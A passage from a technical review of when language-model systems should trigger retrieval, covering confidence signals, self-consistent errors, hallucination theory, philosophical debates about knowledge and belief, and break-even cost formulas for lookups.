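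| Mistral-7B, errors above the best threshold | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, trivia | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Token probability, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Semantic entropy, trivia | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Instruction tuning clearly made semantic entropy worse at detecting confidently wrong answers. Token probability got worse at detecting them on one set of questions and better on the other.

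A bigger gap in this evidence, for a retrieval trigger, is that both papers concentrate on errors where the model already has the answer. *HACK* calls the other kind of confident error an "uninformed guess", in which the model is certain but lacks the knowledge. Retrieval exists to fix these errors, because the right answer has to come from outside the model. Simhi and colleagues confirmed the difference between the two kinds by adding a vector to the model's internal states that nudged it toward truthful answers without giving it new facts. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model knew the answer, but only 5% to 7% of those where it didn't. Their confidence figures show that a trigger will miss some errors, but not how many uninformed guesses it will miss.

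### Errors that repeated sampling cannot catch

Agreement among samples works as a confidence signal when the model's wrong answers vary. If a model is unsure whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Melbourne, some samples will give one and some the other. But if the model assigns 99% of its probability to Sydney, the chance that 15 samples all say "Sydney" is 0.99 to the power of 15, or about 86%. When they all do, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if the model were sure of the right answer. Drawing more samples only measures the same wrong preference more precisely.

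Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors of this kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the model's default answer. They then tested how well different signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. These are the AUROC ranges over four models and two sets of questions:

| Confidence signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
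|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does poorly here almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues picked out these errors for their agreement. Its score can even fall below 0.5, since some right answers vary between samples while these wrong ones never do. The other rows are more informative. Probes do best, while token probability also does little better than chance on self-consistent errors, so a system that switched from samples to probabilities would still miss many of them.

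Tan and colleagues found that in the Qwen and Llama families, errors that vary across samples became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The models date from 2024, however, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. The agreement-based trigger that She and colleagues tested on specialist medical questions also misses self-consistent errors.

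Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may be one cause of self-consistent errors, but one of their results counts against this as the main explanation. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Models trained on similar web text should share popular misconceptions more often than that, although the larger model may have learned some of the right answers.

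### Reasoning before the answer

Many systems now let a model reason in writing before it answers, which tends to improve accuracy but also changes what the probability of the final answer measures. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each model answered each question twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter.

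All seven models became more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. The expected calibration error rose for five of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it went from 0.11 to 0.28. It fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy also improved. But reasoning changes some answers, so each model got partly different questions wrong before and after it. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions where the model chose the same letter both times, and the calibration error rose for all seven models.

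The proposed explanation is that the model predicts the final letter from both the question and its own reasoning. If the reasoning supports option C, then C becomes the likely next token, even if the reasoning is bad. In one example, a model had to pick which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote, wrongly, that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, but then correctly chose slow heartbeat as the answer. It was about 10 percentage points more confident in that choice than when it had answered without reasoning first.

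A trigger that reads the final answer's probability after a chain of reasoning would therefore need a much higher threshold than one that reads a direct answer. It is less clear whether it would also be worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, because Fu and colleagues measured calibration rather than AUROC. A larger increase in confidence for wrong answers does narrow the average gap between wrong and correct answers. In another of their examples, though, a model's confidence was 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning, so a strict enough threshold could still catch the error.

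### Must a calibrated model invent rare facts?

Kalai and Vempala proved that even a calibrated model must invent some rare facts, but their proof doesn't show that the model is confident in what it invents. Critics of confidence triggers sometimes cite this proof. Min and colleagues, for example, complain that models are confidently wrong and then cite the proof as a more fundamental problem.

It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Some of these appear in the training text only once. By a classical result in statistics, the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new. A model that predicts text well must therefore reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. It cannot tell which unseen statements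 are true, and far more of them are false, so when it generates one, it nearly always generates a falsehood. In outline, the bound is:

rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to make up at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. They extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

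In this theorem, a model is "calibrated" if the probability with which it generates each piece of information matches, on average, how often such information occurs in real text. This differs from the usual meaning, which is that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

The theory suggests that invented statements will have low confidence, because the probability reserved for unseen statements is spread over a huge number of them. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, or 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A trigger based on agreement among samples would have caught this easily. A trigger based on token probabilities should have caught it too, if the model spreads its probability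 as the theory implies.

An invented answer can still look confident if a system combines its token probabilities badly. Simhi and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer because later tokens often had high certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Once a model has guessed the first part of a name, the rest may be easy to predict. If the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the next three have 0.98 each, their geometric mean is about 0.66. A trigger that compares this mean with a threshold of 0.5 would not retrieve, while FLARE, which checks every token against the threshold, would.

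The theorem also applies only to the first stage of training, and Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training can reduce invention but worsen calibration. They assume that, on average, the unseen statements are all about equally probable. Without such a condition, the bound weakens as the training text grows, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that it eventually becomes vacuous. A system can also avoid inventions by declining to answer whenever the fact is missing from a reliable database.

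### Guessing is not the same as confidence

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly rather than declined. If a model answers 60 questions wrongly and declines 40, its rate is 60%.

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", but it measures only whether the model answered, not how probable the model's own scores made that answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model can answer even when it has little confidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, an answer with a 5% chance of being right still has a higher expected score than declining, so developers who train for high scores teach their models to guess.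 Of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90%.

The model that guesses on 60% of its failures may therefore have low confidence in many of those guesses. A trigger that uses token probabilities or compares samples could still trigger retrieval for those questions, but a system that retrieves only when the model outputs "I don't know" would miss all of them.

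## Correct answers given with low confidence

A right answer can score low because the model is unsure of the fact, but there are other causes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, which many authors merge. Uncertainty is how widely a model's predictions spread, and confidence is its belief that its answer is right. The predictions can spread widely even when the model has no rival answer.

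### Four causes of a low score

A model may be confident in a fact but uncertain how to phrase it. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which mean the same thing. Because the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, each phrasing takes probability from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and worried that it could make a model pick the wrong multiple-choice option, because a synonym such as "PC" takes probability from "computer".

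*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between phrasings cannot change the model's choice if the probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the right option has 0.6, the runner-up has 0.1, and other strings share 0.3. Even with all of that 0.3, the runner-up would reach only 0.4. But the competition can still cause an unneeded lookup, because the right option scores 0.6 when it might have scored 0.9, and a trigger with a threshold of 0.7 would retrieve.

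A word that carries no factual content can also get a low score. For example, a model that has written "Elizabeth I died" could continue with "in 1603", "at Richmond Palace" or "aged 69", all of them true. The word "in" may then get a low probability even though the model is confident of the date, and FLARE, which checks every token, would retrieve. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats function words such as "in" as certain, and the trigger in *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ignores them. But a list of function words would not include "II", the copied token that DRAGIN flagged in the film example.

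Training can also teach a model to hold back answers it would have got right. Suppose a model is trained under a rule that gives one point for a right answer and takes off nine for a wrong one. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model would do better to reply "I'm not sure". A trigger that treats this reply as low confidence would look up ten such questions to catch about two errors.

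Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they pushed a model's internal states toward honesty while it was running. The model refused to answer more often, and they had trouble detecting the refusals from their confidence score because the model was confident in them. They had to add a separate rule that recognizes the wording of a refusal. They did not retrain the model, so their result is only weak evidence of what training for caution would do.

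A model may be able to recall a fact when asked about it in one direction but not in the other. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig but can't say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it.

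Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 tests. But those tests compared overall distributions of scores, so a model could fail on a few different questions under each phrasing without affecting the result. That would fit Simhi and colleagues' finding that models fail on some questions they otherwise answer reliably when the introduction to the question changes. When a model recalls a fact only weakly, the right answer appears in only some samples, so its confidence score is low even when it is the most common answer.

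### What grouping by meaning can fix

Suppose the model's default answer is that Elizabeth I died in 1603, and the model assigns this exact wording a probability of 0.45 in each of four cases. The last column adds the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, as semantic entropy does before measuring their spread.

| Cause | Possible answers | Score before grouping | Score after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
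| Several phrasings | "1603" 0.45, "In 1603" 0.35, "The year 1603" 0.15, "1601" 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Choice of what to say next | "in 1603" 0.45, "at Richmond Palace" 0.35, "aged 69" 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hedging | "1603" 0.45, "I'm not sure" 0.40, "1601" 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weak recall | "1603" 0.45, "1601" 0.20, "1605" 0.20, "1599" 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the trigger would retrieve in all four cases before grouping and in the last three after it.

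Fadeeva and colleagues propose a score called claim-conditioned probability, which divides the probability of all words with the chosen meaning by the probability of all words that make the same type of claim. They apply it word by word, but it also works for the whole answers in the table. In the second case, only "in 1603" is a claim about the date, so the score is 0.45 / 0.45 = 1. In the third, if "I'm not sure" counts as no claim, the score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. On claims from generated biographies, this score detected errors better than older scores did for all seven models they tested.

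The fourth case correctly stays at 0.45 because the model splits its probability between dates. If the model is well calibrated, answers with this score are right 45% of the time, so even accurate scores will trigger retrieval for some correct answers.

### Whether the unconfident examinee knows

Jiang and colleagues justified FLARE by treating low confidence as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. In the weak-recall case, it is debatable whether the model knows the date. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a person in much the same position knows the same date.

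Colin Radford introduced Jean in a 1966 article, *Knowledge – By Examples*, and Ambardekar describes the case in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, insists he knows no English history. Tom quizzes him anyway, and Jean answers hesitantly, fairly certain that he is wrong. He gets five of ten questions right, including the year of Elizabeth's death, and then supposes that he picked it up "on a Shakespeare course or somewhere".

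Philosophers usually read Radford as arguing that Jean, an imaginary examinee, knew the date but did not believe it. This contradicts the standard view that knowing something requires believing it. A single imaginary case can count against that view because a proper analysis of knowledge has to hold in every possible case, as the encyclopedia article *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains.

Radford's main reason for saying that Jean knows the date is that Jean remembers it. Jean gives the right date because he once learned it, not by a fluke. *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) supports this with a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Knowing is a capacity to get things right, while believing is a tendency to think and act in a certain way. A person can have the capacity without the tendency, just as someone can know how to juggle six balls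 and still drop them most of the time.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also surveyed people on a university campus about a clearer version of the case. A student named Kate has memorized the date, but panics in the last minute of an exam and writes "1603" as what feels like a guess. Of 30 people, 87% said Kate knew the date, while 37% of another 30 said she believed it. How people use these words can't settle what knowledge is, but the results count against the claim that Radford's verdict is plainly counterintuitive.

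David Armstrong dismissed Jean's case as too unclear to test a theory, and Radford replied that "perhaps it is a clear case". Ambardekar raises a more substantial objection. If Jean has a good reason to doubt the date, his evidence is not good enough for knowledge. If he has none, his doubt is irrational and may point to a deeper fault that also makes it hard to credit him with knowledge. The objection seems stronger against Jean, who got half his answers wrong, than against Kate, whose brief panic is little evidence about her memory.

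Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, accept that Kate knows the date but argue that she believes it too. They hold that the belief required for knowledge is only dispositional, meaning that the information is available to the mind whether or not the person consciously endorses it. Kate has stored the date, and it guides her "guess", but panic masks the belief, just as packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking when struck. When they reworded the surveys to bring out this sense of belief, the results reversed.

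Ambardekar responds with the example of a different student, Saraswati, who works out the date from clues in two textbooks. She thinks 1603 is more likely than not and writes it down, but suspends judgment until she has checked it in twelve library books. Her conscious reasoning explains why she got the date right, so we need not suppose that a hidden belief guided her. Ambardekar concedes that Saraswati's evidence is only just sufficient for knowledge, so one could still deny that she knows the date. She didn't need the library lookup to get the right answer, but it was not foolish to check.

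Most of this dispute is about belief. Radford, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, and Rose and Schaffer all accept that an examinee can know a date while feeling unsure of it. If they are right, low confidence doesn't show that knowledge is missing. Kate differs from someone who picks 1603 at random in where her answer came from, and her confidence doesn't reveal that.

The verdict also matters less for a trigger than it might seem. Jean got five answers right and five wrong. If he was equally unsure of all ten, he could not have used his confidence to tell which to check. Looking up all ten would have been reasonable, even though half the lookups would have been unnecessary.

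### Tests of knowledge in models

To measure whether a model knows an answer, Simhi and colleagues required it to be right in six attempts out of six. This test comes close to defining knowledge as confidence. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 0.6 and its only rival has 0.4. One attempt takes the most probable token, so it will be right. The other five are sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which raises the right answer's probability to about 0.69. The model then has only a 16% chance of getting all five right and passing the test.

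Low-confidence correct answers of this kind usually fall into a middle group, which Simhi and colleagues set aside. This group made up only 3% to 5% of questions for the three base models, though the low temperature probably hid some of the variation in their answers.

Calderon and colleagues ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction with different phrasings, and collect eight responses to each question. They count a model as knowing the fact if more than half of its gradable responses to every question are right. This criterion is more tolerant of low confidence, since five right responses out of eight are enough, and an agreement score of 0.63 could easily trigger retrieval. But it is stricter in another way, because a model that can recall the fact in only one direction doesn't count as knowing it.

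In the third test, from *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge in a model's internal states. For each question, they sample 1,000 answers and add the right one if it is missing. A probe then scores every answer. They measure knowledge as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, much like an AUROC within a single question. The model has perfect knowledge of a fact if every right answer outranks every wrong one.

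In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all the BMW answers. By this test, the model encodes the correct answer, even though it would almost always give a wrong one.

| Test | Lucky guess | Unconfident right answer |
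|---|---|---|
| Right in six attempts out of six | Fails, unless the model makes the same guess every time | Usually falls in the middle group |
| Right in most responses to all four questions | Fails, unless the guess works in both directions | Passes if the right answer keeps its majority |
| Right answer ranks first in internal states | Passes only by chance | Passes if it outranks every wrong answer, however improbable it was |

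Repeated sampling can make a consistent guess look like knowledge. If a model gives the same common name whenever it lacks the right one, that guess will occasionally be correct, and then every sample for that question will be correct. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. reduce this problem by excluding facts that are easy to guess.

The internal test has a different weakness. It measures recognition rather than recall, because the researchers may have to supply the right answer before the probe can pick it out. The probe could also learn general features of right answers. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training data and by making it rank many plausible answers to the same question.

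### Knowledge that models hold but do not express

Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gekhman and colleagues found on average 40% more knowledge with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

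A system should not skip retrieval for those questions just because the model "knows" the answer, since the user would still get a wrong answer that a lookup could correct. The trigger should depend on whether the model will express what it knows. The internal test can therefore be a poor guide to when a model can do without documents, even if it is the best guide to what the model has stored.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models by examining only their output. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia text just before the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them.

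Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For these questions, more reasoning might replace a search. It wouldn't help much with recent news or private documents, which the model never stored. A system would also still have to recognize when direct recall was failing, which is much the same problem as deciding when to retrieve.

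### What an unneeded lookup costs

Looking up an answer that was already right takes time and costs a cent at Anthropic's price, plus the price of the extra tokens. The delay may be trivial for one question, but it adds up if a system searches at every sentence, as FLARE can.

Retrieval can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a review of retrieval methods, warns that models may work irrelevant passages into their answers and tend to rely on retrieved text whether or not it is true. Even respected collections contain bad material, such as the fraudulent publications in the medical database PubMed. Retrieved text probably displaces a low-confidence answer more easily than a high-confidence one, so the right answers that trigger retrieval may be the ones most at risk.

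A missed correction usually costs more, because the user gets a wrong answer that a lookup might have fixed. Suppose a right answer is worth V and a search costs c. If b is the chance that a lookup breaks a right answer, an unneeded lookup costs c + bV on average. If f is the chance that it fixes a wrong one, skipping the lookup costs fV − c. The unneeded lookup is the more expensive mistake only if 2c is greater than (f − b)V. Here are three hypothetical cases with a search price of one cent:

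| Situation | Unneeded lookup | Missed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good search (f = 50%, b = 5%), answer worth $1 | 6 cents | 49 cents |
| Poor search (f = 20%, b = 20%), answer worth $1 | 21 cents | 19 cents |
| Good search, answer worth 2 cents | 1.1 cents | 0 cents |

An unneeded lookup is a worse mistake than skipping a needed one when the documents mislead about as often as they help, or when the search costs almost as much as the answer is worth. A slow search has the same effect as an expensive one, for instance in a voice assistant that has to reply at once.

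The totals also depend on how often each mistake happens. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the trigger retrieved for 100 right answers and skipped 150 wrong ones. With the good search and $1 answers, the unneeded lookups would cost $6 and the missed corrections $73.50. If the questions were so easy that the model got nearly all of them right, with 300 unconfident right answers and only 10 confidently wrong ones, the unneeded lookups would cost $18 and the missed corrections $4.90, even though each missed correction would still be about eight times as expensive as an unneeded lookup.

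## Whether a likely error is a reason to retrieve

A lookup improves an answer only if the answer is wrong and the documents make it right. A confidence trigger is based only on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so using one assumes that the documents will correct it. Whether that is a serious flaw depends on how often retrieval fixes wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how much time and money a lookup takes.

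### Four outcomes of a lookup

Retrieval benefit is the change in an answer's quality when the model retrieves. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) calls this utility. If answers are either right or wrong, retrieval can make a wrong answer right (a benefit of +1), make a right answer wrong (−1), or leave its correctness unchanged (0).

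Even a relevant document can turn a model's correct answer into an incorrect one. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" from memory with "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar". It then read a passage about a player who had won the award a record six times, but the passage left out his name, and the model's answer was no longer correct.

A right answer after a lookup doesn't prove that the lookup helped, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) sets two conditions for crediting retrieval with a gain on a question: the model could not answer correctly without the evidence, and the evidence changed its answer. Even if the model cites the right page, retrieval gets no credit when the model could have answered correctly without it.

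Retrieval often has little effect. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared answers from the model Falcon3-10B with and without five Wikipedia passages. The average benefit was positive on all three of their question sets, but for most questions it was near zero. On HotpotQA, where answering a question usually requires facts from several articles, retrieval lowered the score on more than 30% of the questions. Some of these drops may be trivial, since the scores measured how close an answer was in meaning to the reference, and a change of wording can lower such a score slightly.

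### When a lookup is worth its cost

Sah and colleagues propose retrieving only when a lookup's expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses, so those resources have to be expressed in units of accuracy. Let k be the accuracy an operator would give up to avoid one lookup. If k is 0.1, the operator would give up one right answer to avoid ten lookups.

For any group of questions, such as those with confidence above the threshold, let w be the share that the model gets wrong from memory. Let α be the fix rate and β the break rate (the share of right answers that retrieval makes wrong).

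1. Retrieving for the whole group fixes αw answers per question, on average.
2. It also breaks β(1 − w) answers per question.
3. The expected benefit is therefore αw − β(1 − w), and retrieval is worthwhile if this exceeds k.
4. Solving for w gives w > (β + k) / (α + β).

So the system should skip retrieval for a group when its share of wrong answers is below (β + k) / (α + β). Suppose retrieval fixes half of the wrong answers (α = 0.5) and breaks 5% of the right ones (β = 0.05). If lookups carry no penalty (k = 0), the limit is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, so retrieval is worthwhile even for a group of answers that are right 90% of the time. At k = 0.1, the limit rises to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. Once k reaches α, the limit is 100% and no group is worth a lookup.

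With calibrated confidence, the same formula gives the best threshold directly, because an answer with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong. The threshold is 91% when lookups are free and 73% at k = 0.1. In both cases, a threshold of 50%, below which an answer is more likely wrong than right, would skip many worthwhile lookups.

### Five policies on the same 1,000 questions

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 150 of the model's 650 confident answers were wrong, as were 250 of its 350 unconfident ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, five policies compare as follows. The last column subtracts k = 0.1 for each lookup.

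| Policy | Lookups | Right answers | Right answers minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Matched random retrieval | 350 | about 660 | about 625 |
| Confidence trigger | 350 | 720 | 685 |
| Always retrieve | 1,000 | 770 | 670 |
| Retrieve on exactly the wrong answers | 400 | 800 | 760 |

The trigger corrects 125 of the 250 unconfident errors and turns 5 of the 100 unconfident right answers into errors, which raises the number of right answers from 600 to 720. Always retrieving also corrects 75 of the 150 confident errors but turns 25 of the 500 confident right answers into errors, so it yields 50 more right answers than the trigger.

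The break-even formula gives the same result without counting every case. Among the confident answers, 23% are wrong. When lookups carry no penalty, the limit is 9%, so skipping retrieval for these answers is a mistake and the trigger scores lower than always retrieving. At k = 0.1 the limit is 27%, so skipping is right, and the trigger scores 685 against 670 for always retrieving. The model, its confidence scores and its 150 confidently wrong answers are the same in both cases.

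The change comes at k = 0.077, where 650 extra lookups exactly offset the gain of 50 right answers. The trigger's 350 lookups yield 120 right answers, so above k = 0.34 the system would do better never to retrieve. At Anthropic's price of one cent per search, and ignoring tokens and delay, the trigger is the best of the three simple policies when a right answer is worth between about 3 and 13 cents. A cheap consumer service could easily be in that range, but a law firm would not be.

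Retrieving for every wrong answer and no correct ones beats every other policy in the table at both prices, but half of its 400 lookups leave the answer wrong.

### Fix rates and break rates in practice

The values 0.5 and 0.05 are hypothetical, and real ones vary widely with the documents. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured both rates for four open models on trivia questions. The wrong answers were persistent errors, which the model had repeated when asked again. Tran then gave the model the top-ranked sentence from a keyword search of documents on the question, and this fixed only 22% to 27% of the errors.

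Most of the failures came from the search. The models fixed 90 of 111 errors when the top sentence contained the right answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. When Tran showed sentences without the answer to models that had been right, between 22% and 70% of their correct answers became wrong, depending on the model.

With a fix rate of 10% and a break rate of 30%, both within the ranges Tran found for sentences that don't contain the answer, the limit is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. In the 1,000-question example, even the unconfident answers are wrong only 71% of the time, so the best policy would be never to retrieve, even if searching took no time or compute.

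At the other extreme, *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 42.3% to 86.7% without documents and was at least 98.6% with clean documents. In that situation, there is hardly any reason to skip a lookup except to save resources. When the researchers corrupted the meaning of the documents, 25% to 72% of the answers that had been right with clean documents became wrong, and several models did worse than they had without documents.

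Retrieval fixes an error only if the search finds the right document and the model reads it and uses it. If each of these three steps works 80% of the time, the fix rate is about 51%. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested the later steps with hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Even when the page with the answer was placed at the top of the first search results, the models often didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the model's input worked far better, raising accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for a Qwen model and 22.4 for Nvidia's Nemotron compared with an unhelpful passage. Even then, in 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of turns and gave no answer.

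A better confidence score would not repair any of these steps, so if a trigger performs poorly, the operator should measure the fix rate before attributing the problem to the confidence score.

### When confident errors are easier or harder to fix

So far the fix rate has been the same for confident and unconfident errors. If it differs, a trigger can do much better or much worse with the same confidence scores. In the following table, retrieval always fixes 200 of the 400 wrong answers, but the split between confident and unconfident errors varies. The break rate stays at 5%.

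| Fix rate, confident errors | Fix rate, unconfident errors | Right answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 765 |
| 50% | 50% | 720 |
| 80% | 32% | 675 |
| 100% | 20% | 645 |

Always retrieving gives 770 right answers in every row, and matched random retrieval gives about 660. In the top row, the trigger gets nearly as many right answers as always retrieving, with about a third of the lookups, because retrieval wouldn't have fixed most of the errors it misses. In the bottom row, it does worse than random retrieval. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.73 in every row, so it isn't enough on its own to judge whether a trigger is any good.

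There is some evidence that the top row is closest to reality. *ClashEval* (Wu, 2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o, documents that contradicted their answers. The less probable a model's first answer was, the more likely the model was to adopt the document's answer. A confident error should then be harder to fix than an unconfident one, so the trigger loses less by skipping it.

A model that readily gives up low-confidence answers will also give up some that are right. Wu's models dropped correct answers for incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. In the 1,000-question example, these losses are smaller than the gain from fixing more wrong answers, because only 100 of the low-confidence answers are right. If retrieval broke 20% of those instead of 5%, the trigger would yield 15 fewer right answers. In a system where most low-confidence answers are right, the losses could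 easily exceed the gain.

Facts that change over time fit this pattern less well. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that editors of the database Wikidata had changed more than once with facts they had never changed. The models read passages that gave either the original answer or a substitute. Llama-2-7B switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for the unchanging facts and 61% for the changing ones, and two other models showed similar gaps. Among the changing facts, semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, did not correlate with how far a passage moved Llama-2's answers (r = 0.003), so it did not predict where a document would have an effect.

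This is a problem for retrieval, because outdated facts are among the errors it should fix most easily. But the models tested were small and are now old, and Marjanović and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in larger ones. The number of edits is also a crude measure of change, because some edits only correct mistakes.

System design matters too, because a trigger produces a provisional answer before it searches, and the model may stick to that answer if it stays in the conversation. Pagadala and colleagues inserted each model's own wrong answer as an earlier reply, stated as plain fact ("The answer is ..."), then supplied passages that contained the right answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 percentage points lower than with the same passages and no earlier reply. The earlier reply was confident only in its wording, so the experiment doesn't show that errors with high measured confidence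 resist correction. It does suggest removing the provisional answer before the second attempt, which is easy to do. In Sah and colleagues' trigger, the second call contains only the question and the passages.

### Doubt that documents do not cure

How often retrieval fixes an unconfident error also depends on why the model is unsure. FLARE and its successors treat low confidence as a sign of missing knowledge, which a document can supply. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes missing knowledge from conflicting or ambiguous knowledge.

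The first question is who is head coach of Forest Green Rovers, an obscure club. The training text may contain little or nothing about the club, so more reasoning is unlikely to produce the name, and the system should search. The second question is who is head coach of Chelsea. The training text contains several answers that were each correct at some time, such as Thomas Tuchel, Graham Potter, Mauricio Pochettino and Enzo Maresca, so the model may be unsure even though it has seen the current name. Dey and colleagues propose that the model reason for longer in such cases, for example by listing the coaches and choosing the most recent. A single confidence score could be equally low for both questions.

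They propose to measure the two kinds of doubt separately, missing knowledge by how rarely the fact occurs in the training text and conflict by the entropy of the fact's competing versions. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39 if four coaches appear equally often, but only 0.17 if one of them accounts for 97% of the mentions and the others for 1% each. Two small predictors would estimate these quantities from the model's internal states, without repeated sampling. The system would retrieve when the first predictor indicated missing knowledge, and reason further when the second indicated conflict.

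The distinction is useful, but the Chelsea example is a doubtful argument against searching. A current web page would settle the question, while reasoning can only choose among coaches who appear in the training text, so it can't find the right name if the club has hired someone since. Conflict is a better reason to avoid a search when the documents disagree, or when the search is expensive and the model can already work out the answer.

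Dey and colleagues have not yet tested whether splitting the signal into two predictors would improve retrieval triggers. Their preliminary experiment used Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions and triggered retrieval with ordinary single scores. With semantic entropy, the system did 5.9% better than the model alone and 3.3% better than always retrieving. With a second score based on token entropy, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%. All four differences were statistically significant. These results are evidence for plain uncertainty triggers, at least for an old and small model.

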